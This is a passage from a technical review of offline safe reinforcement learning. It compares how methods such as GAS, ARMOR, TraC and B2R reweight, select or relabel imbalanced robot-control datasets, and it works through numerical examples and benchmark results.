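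Hong and colleagues tested the method with three algorithms on 72 imbalanced datasets. In 32 of them, a medium or expert policy produced 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the trajectories and a random policy produced the rest. All trajectories in these datasets start from similar states. Eight more are reduced versions with 50,000 transitions each, a twentieth of the usual size. The other 32 have varied starting states and episode lengths.

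Percentage filtering, one of the comparison methods, trains only on the trajectories with the highest returns. Advantage weighting, another comparison method, comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It draws the transitions of a trajectory with a probability proportional to $e^{(G-V)/\eta}$, where $G$ is the trajectory's return, $V$ is the return expected from its starting state, and $\eta$ here controls how much the weights differ.

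Density-ratio weights led to higher returns than uniform sampling in all three groups of datasets. When starting states were similar, density-ratio weights alone did not beat advantage weighting, but CQL did best with the two combined. When starting states varied, uniform sampling and advantage weighting both did much worse, and the density-ratio methods had the highest returns. Hong and colleagues attribute this to lucky starting states. A poor driver who starts next to the destination can have a high return, and a method that weights whole trajectories by return then copies that driver. DSRL's navigation tasks also have random starting positions, so the same problem could occur there.

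Each of these comparisons used the same data with different weights, which makes them good evidence that uniform sampling can waste reward. They do not show how the loss grows with the imbalance, however, because Hong and colleagues define imbalance by how far the better returns lie above the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G-\bar G,\,0)^2\big],$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return. If poor trajectories earn 10 and good ones earn 100, this measure is about 79 when 1% are good and about 1,013 when half are. It indicates how much room there is for improvement, so it can fall as good trajectories become rarer.

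The method also has no cost term. In a safety task, reckless behaviour may earn the highest rewards, and the weights would then favour it.

### Return labels and goals in GAS

GAS first uses the data to estimate how much reward is achievable within the requested cost, then trains the policy to aim for that estimate. It also adds shorter windows to the dataset, which give it many more examples to learn from. A 400-step episode has 400 returns-to-go but 80,200 possible windows.

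GAS then relabels the returns to imitate requests that a user might make. Suppose a window has a reward of 50 and a cost of 4, and the highest total cost in the dataset is 40. With the paper's settings, GAS replaces the reward with a random number between 45 and 55 and the cost with one between 4 and 40. GAS only raises the cost label, because behaviour with a cost of 4 also meets any looser limit.

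Two networks, the goal functions, receive the relabelled numbers. They learn from the true returns, here 50 and 4, to predict the reward and cost that the policy should aim for. CDT's relabelled copies instead train the policy directly on rewards that were never earned. In a test at 20% of the maximum cost, GAS stayed safe as Liu and colleagues raised the requested reward, but a version without relabelling was safe only for a narrow range of requests.

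The goal for reward should be close to the best return in the data, but the very best return may reflect luck. GAS therefore uses expectile regression, which finds the number $m$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\alpha-\mathbf{1}(x<m)|\,(x-m)^2\big].$$

Here $x$ is a recorded return and $\mathbf{1}(x<m)$ is 1 when the return is below $m$ and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.5$, the expectile is the mean. With the paper's $\alpha=0.8$, returns above $m$ count four times as much as those below it. If 80% of the returns are 20 and the other 20% are 80, the mean is 32 and the 0.8 expectile is 50. The 0.99 expectile is about 78, close to the maximum.

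If the rare high returns came from luck, a goal of 78 would be too ambitious. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the DroneRun task, GAS broke the cost limit at $\alpha=0.99$ but did well with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.5 it behaved much like CDT.

The policy's loss uses similar weights. A transition whose return meets the reward goal gets a weight of 0.8, and one that falls short gets 0.2. The weight is zero if the cost goal is at or above the requested cost. So even when GAS samples the data uniformly, transitions that meet the reward goal count more in the loss.

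### Dataset reshaping

For dataset reshaping, Liu and colleagues estimate the distribution of rewards at each level of cost-to-go and put the transitions in the top $q$ of each distribution into a subset $D^q$. They then draw each training sample from $D^q$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and from the whole dataset otherwise.

The paper uses $q=10\%$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Half of the draws come from the subset, and a tenth of the other half also land in it by chance, so the top tenth receives $0.5+0.5\times0.1=55\%$ of all draws. In a batch of 2,048, the size used in the paper, that is about 1,126 transitions instead of 205. The remaining 90% of the data share 45% of the draws. Each transition in the subset therefore appears $(0.55/0.10)/(0.45/0.90)=11$ times as often as any other. In general, the ratio is

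$$1+\frac{\varepsilon}{q(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

A larger subset dilutes the emphasis on the best data. The following figures assume $\varepsilon=0.5$.

| Size of the subset, $q$ | Draws from the subset | Frequency relative to other transitions | Draws from the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 11 times | 55% |
| 20% | 60% | 6 times | 30% |
| 40% | 70% | 3.5 times | 17.5% |
| 100% | 100% | no other transitions | 10% |

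Reshaping leaves the distribution of costs unchanged because the subset takes the same share at every cost level. If 80% of the transitions have a low cost-to-go, so do 80% of the draws. Reshaping only shifts the draws towards higher rewards within each level, from conservative to ideal transitions at low cost and from less to more rewarding ones at high cost.

This approach has no effect in the one-decision illustration. Each of the three actions has its own cost and a fixed reward, so no transition has a higher reward than others at the same cost, and reshaping leaves the shares unchanged. In real data, costs vary more finely, and the result depends on how the software groups them. If it groups nearby costs together, the top tenth by reward will tend to contain the higher-cost transitions in each group.

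A high reward-to-go can also reflect the time left in the episode. Suppose a slow robot drives for 400 steps without any cost and earns 0.1 per step, while a faster one earns 0.2 per step and has its last near-collision 50 steps before the end. Together they give 450 transitions with a cost-to-go of zero. The top tenth by reward-to-go are all from the slow robot's first 45 steps, which have a reward-to-go of 35.6 to 40, whereas the faster robot's last 50 steps have at most 10. The paper's reshaping would draw the slow robot's steps more often, because it compares transitions by cost and reward without adjusting for time left.

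### The reshaping ablation

Liu and colleagues tested reshaping on a single task, DroneCircle, at several cost limits. They varied $q$ and $\varepsilon$ in separate experiments and plotted the results alongside those of GAS without reshaping. They report that GAS is robust when $q$ is at most 40% but sensitive when $q$ is extremely large. They also report that $\varepsilon$ mainly affects how efficiently GAS learns early in training and does not affect the final results.

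These findings conflict if both concern the final policy. At $q=100\%$ the subset is the whole dataset, and at $\varepsilon=0$ training never draws from the subset separately, so both settings are uniform sampling and should give the same final results. The findings agree if a very large $q$ makes training slower or less stable without changing the final results. That reading also fits Liu and colleagues' stated purpose for reshaping, which is to improve training stability and efficiency.

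The ablation provides evidence that drawing some transitions more often speeds up early learning on one task, but not that it makes the final policy safer or more rewarding. It also suggests that strongly favoring the best data is unnecessary on that task, since at $q=40\%$ only 17.5% of the draws come from the best tenth of the data.

Long training may explain why the final results hardly changed. On CarCircle, a similar task for which the paper gives the number of training steps, GAS makes 400,000 updates with batches of 2,048. The dataset has at most 435,000 transitions, so uniform sampling draws each one about 1,900 times. Even without reshaping, then, training uses the rare ideal transitions many times. Their small share could still matter if the network lacked the capacity to fit them, but the DroneCircle result shows no sign of that. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the policy's loss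 may also have some of the same effect as reshaping.

Other parts of GAS have better support than reshaping. Without the shorter windows, GAS did worse in almost every comparison and exceeded the limit at strict settings. Liu and colleagues also analyse the windows, the relabelling and the expectile goals mathematically, but not the reshaping. GAS's overall results are therefore weak evidence that uniform sampling was the main problem.

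### Reweighting by reward and cost in OASIS

Before they turned to generated data, Yao and colleagues tried to correct the recorded data with weights. They adapted the reward-based approach of Hong and colleagues by giving all transitions in a trajectory the weight

$$w(\tau)\propto \exp\!\big(\alpha_1 R(\tau)^2+\alpha_2(C(\tau)-\kappa)^2\big),$$

with $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=1$. A formula of this form is known as a Boltzmann weight.

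As printed, the formula gives more weight to trajectories whose cost is far from the limit $\kappa$, including those far above it. Suppose rewards and costs run from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.2. A reckless trajectory with reward 1 and cost 1 gets a weight of 5.2, an ideal one with reward 0.8 and cost 0.2 gets 1.9, and a slow one with reward 0.2 and no cost gets 1.1. With a minus sign before the cost term, the reckless trajectory's weight falls to 1.4 and the ideal one has the highest weight. The plus sign may be a misprint, since the printed formula would work against the stated aim of safer data.

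Yao and colleagues report that reweighting worked on the full dataset but did not work well on the tempting data, which have few safe trajectories. They attribute this to the absence of the necessary data. Reweighting can make a few good trajectories a large share of the training draws, but those trajectories may not cover the states that the policy will reach. The result on the full dataset fits the findings of Hong and colleagues, because that dataset already contained the good trajectories and reweighting changed only their influence.

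The paper presents this test in plots without a table of scores, so it is hard to tell how much the weights improved reward or cost. It also leaves out the conservative dataset, where reweighting probably fails too if rewarding behaviour is missing.

### ARMOR's weights for safe behaviour

GAS is meant to correct an excess of conservative transitions. In *Safe Robot Control through Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Scale Distribution Debiasing*, Li, Wang and Zhao (2026) worry instead that imbalanced data push the policy towards unsafe behaviour. (This is not the Li who led the survival-instinct paper.) Their method, ARMOR, uses the same public datasets as GAS. For each task, the researchers tabulate the share of steps with a non-zero cost and the share of trajectories within the limit, and conclude that both are low.

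ARMOR's strict cost limits explain part of the difference. On AntRun, where the highest total cost is 150, ARMOR uses a limit of 5, whereas GAS uses limits from 15 to 135. ARMOR's limit is 5 for all the BulletSafetyGym tasks, 10 for the velocity tasks and 20 for the rest.

ARMOR combines two weights. The first applies to whole trajectories and equals $1+\beta$ if the total cost is within the limit and 1 otherwise. If a share $p$ of the data lies within the limit, weighting raises it to

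$$\frac{(1+\beta)p}{(1+\beta)p+1-p}.$$

The weight changes little when nearly all trajectories are already within the limit. With $\beta=1$, it raises the share within the limit from 10% to 18%, but from 95% to only 97%.

The second weight singles out transitions where the recorded action looks safe but a slightly different one might not be. ARMOR adds small random changes to the action and uses a critic to predict the short-term cost of each version. If the recorded action's predicted cost is within the remaining budget, the margin $m$ is the amount by which the worst altered action exceeds that budget. Otherwise $m$ is zero. The weight is

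$$\min\!\Big(1+\frac{m}{\bar m},\,w_{\max}\Big),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average margin in the batch. Suppose the remaining budget is 1, and the critic predicts a short-term cost of 0.2 for the recorded action and 1.3 for the worst altered one. The margin is then 0.3. If the average margin is 0.1, the formula gives 4, which the default cap reduces to 2.

This second weight could help a policy use more of its budget, since a fast robot passes closer to people than a slow one. But it applies only in a narrow range of cases. In training, the remaining budget is the recorded cost-to-go. The short-term critic discounts future costs by a factor of 0.3 per step, so if each step costs 0 or 1, the true short-term cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.3)$, or about 1.43. With an accurate critic, the margin is therefore positive only where the recorded cost-to-go is 0 or 1. At 0, the critic must also predict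 zero cost for the recorded action, and a tiny overestimate would remove the extra weight. Li and colleagues note that a discount factor that is too small pushes these weights towards 1. They chose 0.3 because it gave the best reward of the four values they tried, with competitive cost.

ARMOR multiplies the two weights, divides by their average and clips the result to between 0.8 and 2.0. The most heavily weighted transition therefore counts at most 2.5 times as much as the least, compared with 11 times under GAS's reshaping. The weights apply only to the part of the policy's loss that trains it to imitate recorded actions. Separate terms push the policy towards actions with high predicted reward and penalise predicted long-term cost above the budget.

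Li and colleagues ablated ARMOR on four navigation tasks. Removing both weights raised the normalised cost, which suggests that reweighting helped safety at these strict limits. The complete method had the lowest cost on three of the four tasks. Costs also rose when they replaced the shared critic with separate ones for reward and cost, and exceeded the limit on most tasks when they replaced the diffusion policy with a simpler one. Reweighting is thus one of several parts that ARMOR needs to stay within its limits.

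The ablation never removes only one of the two weights, so the results do not show whether the trajectory weight or the boundary weight lowered the cost. The discussion also focuses on cost, but a lower cost is an improvement only while the policy is over the limit. Once the policy is under the limit, a further reduction in cost could mean lost reward.

Li and colleagues also tried a narrower and a wider clipping range, which capped the largest weight at about 1.7 and 4.2 times the smallest. Training went much as before, so the exact strength of the weights seems to matter little within that range. The complete method still exceeded the cost limit on CarButton1, as did several other methods. FISOR met the limit there, but its normalised reward was negative.

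### Safer policies and more cautious ones

Li and colleagues prove that increasing $\beta$ always lowers the average cost of the weighted data, as long as trajectories within the limit have a lower average cost than the others. This holds even if the average is already below the limit, so the same weight that corrects a dataset with an average above the limit can make a dataset already below it more conservative. The proof does not cover the effect on reward.

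The one-decision illustration shows the difference. The cost limit is 1. The careful action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, the aggressive action has a reward of 5 and a cost of 5, and the ideal action has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. One log contains 90% careful, 8% aggressive and 2% ideal actions, and the other swaps the careful and aggressive shares. Each table cell gives the reward and then the cost of a policy that clones the weighted data.

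| Weights | Mostly careful log | Mostly aggressive log |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1.38 / 0.42 | 4.66 / 4.52 |
| In proportion to $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 4.29 / 3.92 | 4.99 / 4.96 |
| 2.5 times for actions within the limit | 1.20 / 0.19 | 4.26 / 3.96 |
| 11 times for the ideal action | 1.82 / 0.52 | 4.55 / 3.93 |

The clone of the mostly careful log is safe, but weighting by reward raises its cost to almost four times the limit. Weights of $e^{-\text{cost}}$, which favour the careful action, have the opposite effect. ARMOR's largest ratio, 2.5, lowers the clone's cost for both logs. This brings the clone of the mostly aggressive log closer to safety. With the mostly careful log, it only reduces reward, because the clone was already within the limit.

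Extra weight on the ideal action raises the reward in the first log without breaking the limit and lowers the cost in the second. However, this weighting requires a rule that identifies ideal actions, and GAS's reshaping cannot identify them here because it compares rewards only at equal cost.

None of these weights makes the policy cloned from the mostly aggressive log safe. The actions within the limit would need 45 times the weight of the aggressive action to make it safe, which is far beyond ARMOR's clipping range. ARMOR therefore depends on its cost critic to remove most of the excess cost, and that critic learns from data in which costly steps are rare.

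The trajectory costs and the limit are known before training, so a designer can check how most trajectories compare with the limit. If most exceed it, giving more weight to those within it should improve safety. If most are already well below it, the extra weight has to go to the more rewarding ones, or it will make a cautious policy even more cautious.

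## Experiments that select whole trajectories

Selection is the extreme form of reweighting, in which each trajectory gets a weight of one or zero. BC-Safe selects trajectories this way, but it needs the total cost of every trajectory, which a real log may not contain. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming select trajectories using much less information and give a statistical guarantee for the selection. They also compare selecting whole trajectories with selecting short segments and with weighting single transitions.

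### A safety score and a tested threshold

The method first learns which states are dangerous from pairs of 30-step clips. For each pair, it needs only a judgement of which clip is safer. In the experiments, the simulator's cost function supplied these judgements for 1,000 pairs per task, so no human labeller took part. A network $V$ assigns a number to each state, and training pushes the safer clip's sum above the other's. The model's probability that clip $A$ is safer than clip $B$ is

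$$P(A \text{ safer than } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\sum_{s\in B}V(s)-\sum_{s\in A}V(s)\big)}.$$

Training constrains only these sums, so $V$ can be wrong about individual states. Each trajectory's score is therefore the average of $V$ over all its states, where these errors tend to cancel.

The next step sets the minimum score for selecting a trajectory. Haroon and Fleming draw 200 trajectories at random and label each as within or over the cost limit. They then test whether the share of unsafe trajectories in the top 15% of the dataset by score is at most $\alpha$. If it is, they test the top 20% and continue in 5-point steps up to the top 70%, stopping at the first failure. They keep the largest selection that passed.

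Suppose a dataset has 2,000 trajectories, so the top 15% contains 300, and 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories are in that group. With $\alpha=25\%$, the test assumes that just over a quarter of the 300 are unsafe and calculates the probability of finding as few unsafe trajectories among the 30 as were observed. The selection passes if this probability is at most $\delta=10\%$. It passes with four unsafe trajectories out of 30 and fails with five, so at most 13% of the sample can be unsafe, although the certificate allows up to 25% of the 300 to be.

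The policy then clones the selected trajectories. If even the top 15% fails, the procedure issues no certificate, and the policy instead clones a cautious selection whose size is a lower estimate of the share of safe trajectories in the dataset.

The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\text{a certificate is issued and } u(S)>\alpha\big]\le\delta,$$

where $u(S)$ is the share of unsafe trajectories in the selection $S$. With the paper's settings, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe. The chance comes from the random draw of the 200 labelled trajectories.

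The chance that a particular certificate is wrong can exceed $\delta$. It is at most $\delta$ divided by the probability of certification, or 20% if the procedure certifies half the time. On AntVelocity, fewer than 1% of repeated draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. More importantly, the guarantee covers the training set and not the policy, so it puts no limit on the cost of a clone trained on a certified selection.

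At $\alpha=25\%$, four of the 15 main tasks received a certificate: HalfCheetahVelocity, Walker2dVelocity, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. Counting the fallback selections, the cloned policies met the cost limit on 12 tasks. BC-Safe, which uses a label for every trajectory, met it on the same 12. A classifier trained directly on the 200 labels led to safe policies on 11, so the clip comparisons account for little of the success. Their main benefit is leaving all 200 labels free for the test.

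### Transitions, segments and trajectories

Haroon and Fleming compared trajectory selection with transition weights on the five velocity tasks and the four Goal tasks. They gave each transition a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$, capped at 20, where $A$ is an advantage computed from the safety value and $\beta$ controls how much the weights differ. To check whether errors in the learned value were the problem, they also tried two exact values, one from the cost of each step and one from the discounted cost-to-go.

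| Training data for the clone | Tasks within the limit, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Transitions weighted by exact step cost | 2 |
| Transitions weighted by exact cost-to-go | 1 |
| Transitions weighted by the learned value | 7 |
| Trajectories truly within the limit (BC-Safe) | 8 |
| Trajectories selected by the full procedure | 8 |

With exact step costs, the weighted clone had a cost of 235 on HalfCheetahVelocity and 169 on AntVelocity, against a limit of 20. Cloning all the HalfCheetah data without weights gave a cost of 106, so the weights made the HalfCheetah policy worse.

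The learned value did much better than the exact ones. Haroon and Fleming explain that exact costs are sparse, whereas the network also assigns danger to neighbouring states and so gives an early warning. Exact values are therefore not the most favourable input for transition weights, and their failure is weaker evidence against the weights than it seems. With the learned value, the more common problem was lost reward. The reward was 544 on HalfCheetah, against 2,124 with trajectory selection, and 76 on Hopper, against 998.

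PointGoal1 is an exception, because weighting transitions did better there than selecting whole trajectories. As the transition weights became sharper, the cost fell from 30.5 to 16.4, against a limit of 25, and the reward fell from 17.5 to 10.8. The clone of selected trajectories had a cost of 8.8 and a reward of only 7.5. The clone and the policy with the sharpest weights were both safe, so the usual ranking puts the weighted policy first for its higher reward. On CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, no setting of the weights met the limit. Haroon and Fleming had predicted in writing that no setting would meet it on any of the three tasks, and they report that the prediction failed on PointGoal1.

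Selection by segment did worst. A policy cloned from only the safe segments met the limit on two of the 15 tasks, even though the filter used exact cost labels. Haroon and Fleming argue that safety depends on manoeuvres that last many steps, such as slowing down well before a crossing and then steering around the people there, and that splitting trajectories into segments breaks these up.

Another contributing cause is probably that the filter removes violations but keeps the approach to each one. A 1,000-step trajectory contains about 33 segments of 30 steps, so if all its violations fall in five of them, the filter keeps the other 28. The clone then learns the dangerous approach from data that omit the collision, as with a log of interrupted trips.

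### A corridor where transition weights fail

Proposition 4 of the paper describes a case in which transition weights fail even though the data contain perfect examples. A corridor has $T$ steps, and the state records only the step number. At each step the agent takes either a safe action or a risky one with a cost of 1, and the cost limit is zero. A share $q$ of the trajectories comes from an expert that always acts safely. The rest come from a policy that takes the safe action with probability $p_s$ at each step, so the overall share of safe actions is $\bar p=q+(1-q)p_s$.

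If safe transitions have $W$ times the weight of risky ones, the clone takes the safe action with probability

$$p'=\frac{\bar p\,W}{\bar p\,W+1-\bar p},$$

and the probability of a run without any cost is $(p')^T$. With $q=0.2$ and $p_s=0.7$, 76% of the recorded actions are safe. A weight ratio of 20 raises this to 98.4%, but the chance of 1,000 safe steps in a row is still below one in a million. A 90% chance would require a ratio of about 3,000, and the required ratio grows roughly in proportion to the length of the corridor. Selecting the zero-cost trajectories solves the problem immediately, because they contain only safe actions.

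The failure depends on the limit being zero and the weights being capped. With a ratio of 20, the clone takes about 15.5 risky actions in 1,000 steps, so it would meet an average-cost limit of 20, the limit for the velocity tasks. A filter that deletes every risky transition would produce a perfectly safe policy, and an accurate cost critic would prefer the safe action at every step. Proposition 4 shows that moderate weights cannot enforce a hard constraint over a long episode, but it does not rule out other methods that work with single transitions.

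### Selection by reward

If cautious trajectories are safe and unrewarding, selecting trajectories with low rewards might be enough to find safe data. Haroon and Fleming tested this and two other simple rules. With each rule, they kept as many trajectories as there are safe ones in the dataset. The table gives the reward and then the cost on the velocity tasks, in the simulator's own units. The cost limit is 20.

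| Task | Random | Highest return | Lowest return | Highest safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,646 / 84 | 2,805 / 105 | 1,739 / 109 | 2,103 / 3 |
| Walker2d | 2,703 / 73 | 2,849 / 69 | 1,981 / 109 | 2,696 / 1 |
| Ant | 2,924 / 193 | 2,984 / 96 | 2,847 / 189 | 2,540 / 1 |
| Hopper | 613 / 85 | 1,404 / 139 | 218 / 48 | 1,326 / 20 |
| Swimmer | 128 / 108 | 174 / 93 | 4 / 1 | 122 / 34 |

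Random selection was unsafe on 14 of the 15 tasks, and highest-return selection was unsafe on all 15. Lowest-return selection was safe on eight tasks but exceeded the cost limit on four of the five velocity tasks. It was safe on the fifth, Swimmer, only because the robot hardly moved. A trajectory with a low reward can therefore still have a high cost.

Low reward is a useful guide to low cost only where the two rise together. On PointCircle1 their correlation is 0.89, and selecting the lowest-return trajectories gave a cost of 4 against a limit of 25. On HalfCheetah the correlation is 0.35. The lowest-return trajectories had an average cost of 40, well below the dataset's average of 115 but twice the limit, and the clone's cost was even higher. Haroon and Fleming suggest that such trajectories are too incoherent for a clone to reproduce either their reward or their cost.

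### Retraining CDT on certified data

Requesting a lower cost hardly made CDT safer on the Goal and Button tasks. When Haroon and Fleming lowered the target on CarGoal1 from 25 to 5, the actual cost rose from 37.8 to 40.9. CDT exceeded the limit at every target on all eight of these tasks.

For each of the four tasks that received certificates, they then retrained CDT on three certified selections, with three training runs per selection. All 36 runs met the limit. The table shows the reward and cost for one selection per task.

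| Task | Cost limit | CDT on all data | CDT on a certified selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 2,756 / 5 | 2,048 / 1 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 2,712 / 1 | 2,686 / 3 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 26.1 / 36.9 | 7.5 / 6.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 20.2 / 36.8 | 5.2 / 5.4 |

The retrained versions had to omit CDT's relabelled copies, which need a wide range of costs. This omission doesn't explain the improvement, because CDT trained on all the data was even less safe without the copies on both Goal tasks.

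The certificate had to be strict, because when $\alpha$ rose to 40%, CDT exceeded the limit on at least one selection from each of the four Goal tasks. A plain clone was still safe on 22 of the 24 selections. A clone averages over its data, so a minority of unsafe trajectories has limited influence on it, but asking CDT for high reward can single out that minority.

### Clean data and an unsafe policy

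On SwimmerVelocity, only 14.5% of the trajectories in the fallback selection were unsafe, but the clone had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. A clone trained on a larger selection based on the same scores had a cost of 15. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the stricter selection had removed data the clone needed. BC-Safe had a cost of 37 on this task even though its training data contained no unsafe trajectories.

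Selections with a smaller share of unsafe trajectories usually produce policies with lower cost. Across 235 pairs of selections and clones, that share explained about 41% of the variation in cost after allowing for differences between tasks. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and checking the policy itself requires test runs. With 2,000 test episodes for each trained policy, Haroon and Fleming could certify that the average cost was within the limit on 10 of the 15 tasks.

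### The price in reward

Selection often leaves a policy far below the cost limit. On CarGoal1, where the limit is 25, a clone of all the data earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 22. The full procedure earned 8.5 at a cost of 8, so it lost almost half the reward even though the clone already met the limit. The difference was larger on DroneRun, one of five extra BulletSafetyGym tasks with a limit of 10. The clone of the selected trajectories earned 42 at zero cost, while CDT earned 402 at a cost of 3 using all the data.

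The safety score contributes to this caution. On PointGoal1, its rank correlation is −0.66 with cost and −0.79 with reward, so a high score indicates low reward more reliably than it indicates low cost. The score also favours trajectories far below the limit, whereas BC-Safe accepts every trajectory within it. On AntVelocity, BC-Safe earned a reward of 2,871 at a cost of 6, and the full procedure earned 2,499 at a cost of 1.

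Haroon and Fleming tried to recover reward inside the certified selections. One rule keeps the half with the highest returns. Another draws each trajectory with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(\operatorname{clip}(z,-k,k)\big),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its return exceeds the selection's average and $k$ is a cap. With $k=2$, the best trajectories can appear about 55 times as often as the worst.

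On HalfCheetah this raised the reward from 2,104 to 2,271 at almost no cost. On CarGoal1 it barely changed the reward, and on PointGoal1 the reward was lower than for the ordinary clone, although the two used partly different selections. Filtering for return can recover only reward that remains in the selection, and it is dangerous if many unsafe trajectories remain. On Hopper, which received no certificate, keeping the top half by return led to a cost of 82 against a limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore apply these rules only to certified selections.

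### Low reward as a reason for rejection

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, select trajectories by both safety and reward. Their method, TraC, labels the safe trajectories with the highest reward desirable and all unsafe trajectories undesirable. It can also label the safe trajectories with the lowest reward undesirable. Training raises the probability of desirable trajectories and lowers that of undesirable ones.

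TraC first clones the whole dataset to obtain a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then scores each trajectory by

$$\psi(\tau)=k\sum_t \gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $k$ is now a scaling constant. The score is positive if the new policy makes the recorded actions more likely than the reference does. A logistic function turns it into a probability that the trajectory is desirable, and the policy learns to classify the trajectories correctly. Simply minimising the log-probability of bad actions would be unstable, because that quantity has no lower bound. In TraC, an undesirable trajectory has little further effect once the policy has made it unlikely enough.

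In the DSRL tests, TraC met the average cost limit on 34 of 38 tasks, including all the BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive tasks. On MetaDrive, its average normalised reward was 0.53 at a normalised cost of 0.55, whereas BC-Safe's was 0.18 at a similar cost. This suggests that much of BC-Safe's caution comes from imitating every safe trajectory equally.

The results do not show that rejecting low-reward safe trajectories helps. Gong and colleagues did this only for the SafetyGymnasium tasks, where they labelled the lower-reward half of the safe trajectories undesirable. Elsewhere they left the lower-reward safe trajectories out of both the desirable and undesirable groups. They tested the effect of rejecting these trajectories on only two tasks, neither from SafetyGymnasium. On AntCircle, it made little difference to reward, and cost was lowest without it. On a MetaDrive task, both reward and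 cost fell as a larger share of the safe trajectories was rejected.

Unsafe examples were more clearly useful. In tests on three tasks, Gong and colleagues got the best results when they trained on both desirable and undesirable trajectories. When they trained only on undesirable ones, the policy learned what to avoid but had no example of what to do instead, and its reward was very low.

### One cost budget for all safe trajectories

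*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by a problem with CDT. Users normally request a cost equal to the limit, but few recorded trajectories may have costs very close to it, even if many safe ones have lower costs.

Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), discards every trajectory over the limit and changes the cost labels of the rest. If $\hat C_t$ is the cost-to-go at step $t$ and $c_i$ is the cost of step $i$, the new label is

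$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\kappa-C(\tau)=\kappa-\sum_{i<t}c_i.$$

Every safe trajectory now starts with a label equal to the limit. With a limit of 10, the label for a delivery with a total cost of 3 goes from 10 to 7 instead of from 3 to 0. The second form of the equation shows that the label is now the unspent budget and no longer gives the cost of the rest of the trajectory. The filter provides most of the safety. B2R leaves the reward-to-go unchanged, so the user can still use it to ask for the more rewarding safe behaviour.

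B2R met the average limit on 35 of 38 DSRL tasks, failing on CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and AntCircle. On MetaDrive it had a reward of 0.72 at a cost of 0.62, far more reward than BC-Safe, although both filter by the same limit. Filtering by cost therefore need not make the policy over-conservative, provided the learner can distinguish rewarding safe trajectories from slow ones. But the two methods also use different networks, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement. The comparison with TraC is also uncertain, because Su and colleagues list a MetaDrive reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05 for TraC, which are not the figures Gong and colleagues published.

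In tests on nine tasks, removing the new labels raised the cost on nearly all of them and left the reward unchanged. Removing the filter also raised the cost. But the method needs enough safe data, and as on Swimmer, a selection of only safe trajectories can be too small. At a cost limit of 10, B2R with only 5% of the safe trajectories had a normalised cost of 2.50 on BallCircle and 2.37 on DroneCircle. With 20%, it met the limit on both, but its normalised cost on one MetaDrive task was 2.57.

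The paper's safety theorem gives less assurance than these experiments. The theorem's conclusion is that the cost is likely to stay below the limit, but the proof only shows that the cost is likely to stay below the limit plus half a safety margin.

### Why stitching succeeds on other tasks

These results seem to conflict with those from methods that combine parts of different trajectories. GAS did worse without its short windows, and OASIS trained safe policies on short generated sequences. Several differences could explain the apparent conflict.

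One difference is the information the learner has about each part of a trajectory. A policy cloned from safe segments imitates them all equally. GAS can associate a costly window with a different request, and a critic includes a later violation in the predicted cost of the steps before it.

The ability to compare actions also matters. Haroon and Fleming scored alternative actions in each state using full cost labels and a learned model of the environment. Their policies met the cost limit on four of the five velocity tasks. On AntVelocity, the policy earned a reward of 2,881 at a cost of 5, a higher reward than trajectory selection achieved. Speed is part of the state in these tasks, and single actions change it, so judging one step at a time may be enough. The method exceeded the limit on three of the four Goal tasks, perhaps because avoiding an obstacle takes a longer sequence of actions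 and the layout changes between episodes.

Episode length and the cost limit affect how much a small error matters. Suppose a stitched policy takes a bad action on 3% of steps, and each bad action adds 1 to the cost and loses one step's reward. The policy loses 3% of its reward regardless of episode length. Its cost is 6 in a 200-step episode but 30 in a 1,000-step episode, and 30 exceeds the limit of 25 on the Goal tasks. The OASIS tasks have shorter episodes, and many of the limits in the GAS experiments are much looser.

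CDT's results also differ by type of task. A low enough cost target made it safe on all five extra BulletSafetyGym tasks, unlike on the Goal and Button tasks, and it earned more than the selection methods on those five. But CDT does not stitch the way GAS does, and Haroon and Fleming did not include GAS in their comparison.

Like BC-Safe, B2R discards trajectories that exceed the limit, including the good parts that a stitching method could join. Su and colleagues prove that B2R loses no reward compared with training only on trajectories near the limit, but their proof does not consider stitching. Selection works well when the log contains enough complete trajectories that are both safe and rewarding, but stitching can help more when the good behaviour is scattered across trajectories that fail as a whole.

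## Benchmark comparisons at tight and loose cost limits

Much of the published evidence on safe offline learning comes from benchmark tables, for which researchers train several methods on the same DSRL data and compare reward and cost. The tables show whether a policy exceeded the cost limit or gave up reward. They are weaker evidence of why, because the methods differ in many ways besides how they treat cautious data. Each cell in the tables below gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

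### Cloning and critics in the 2023 results

The first DSRL results are now mainly of historical interest, but their comparison of BC-All and BC-Safe is unusually well controlled because the two use the same learner and differ only in their data. The table gives averages over 15 SafetyGymnasium, five BulletSafetyGym and three MetaDrive tasks.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
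|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.57 / 3.35 | 0.49 / 2.09 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| CDT | 0.48 / 1.01 | 0.66 / 1.08 | 0.34 / 0.59 |
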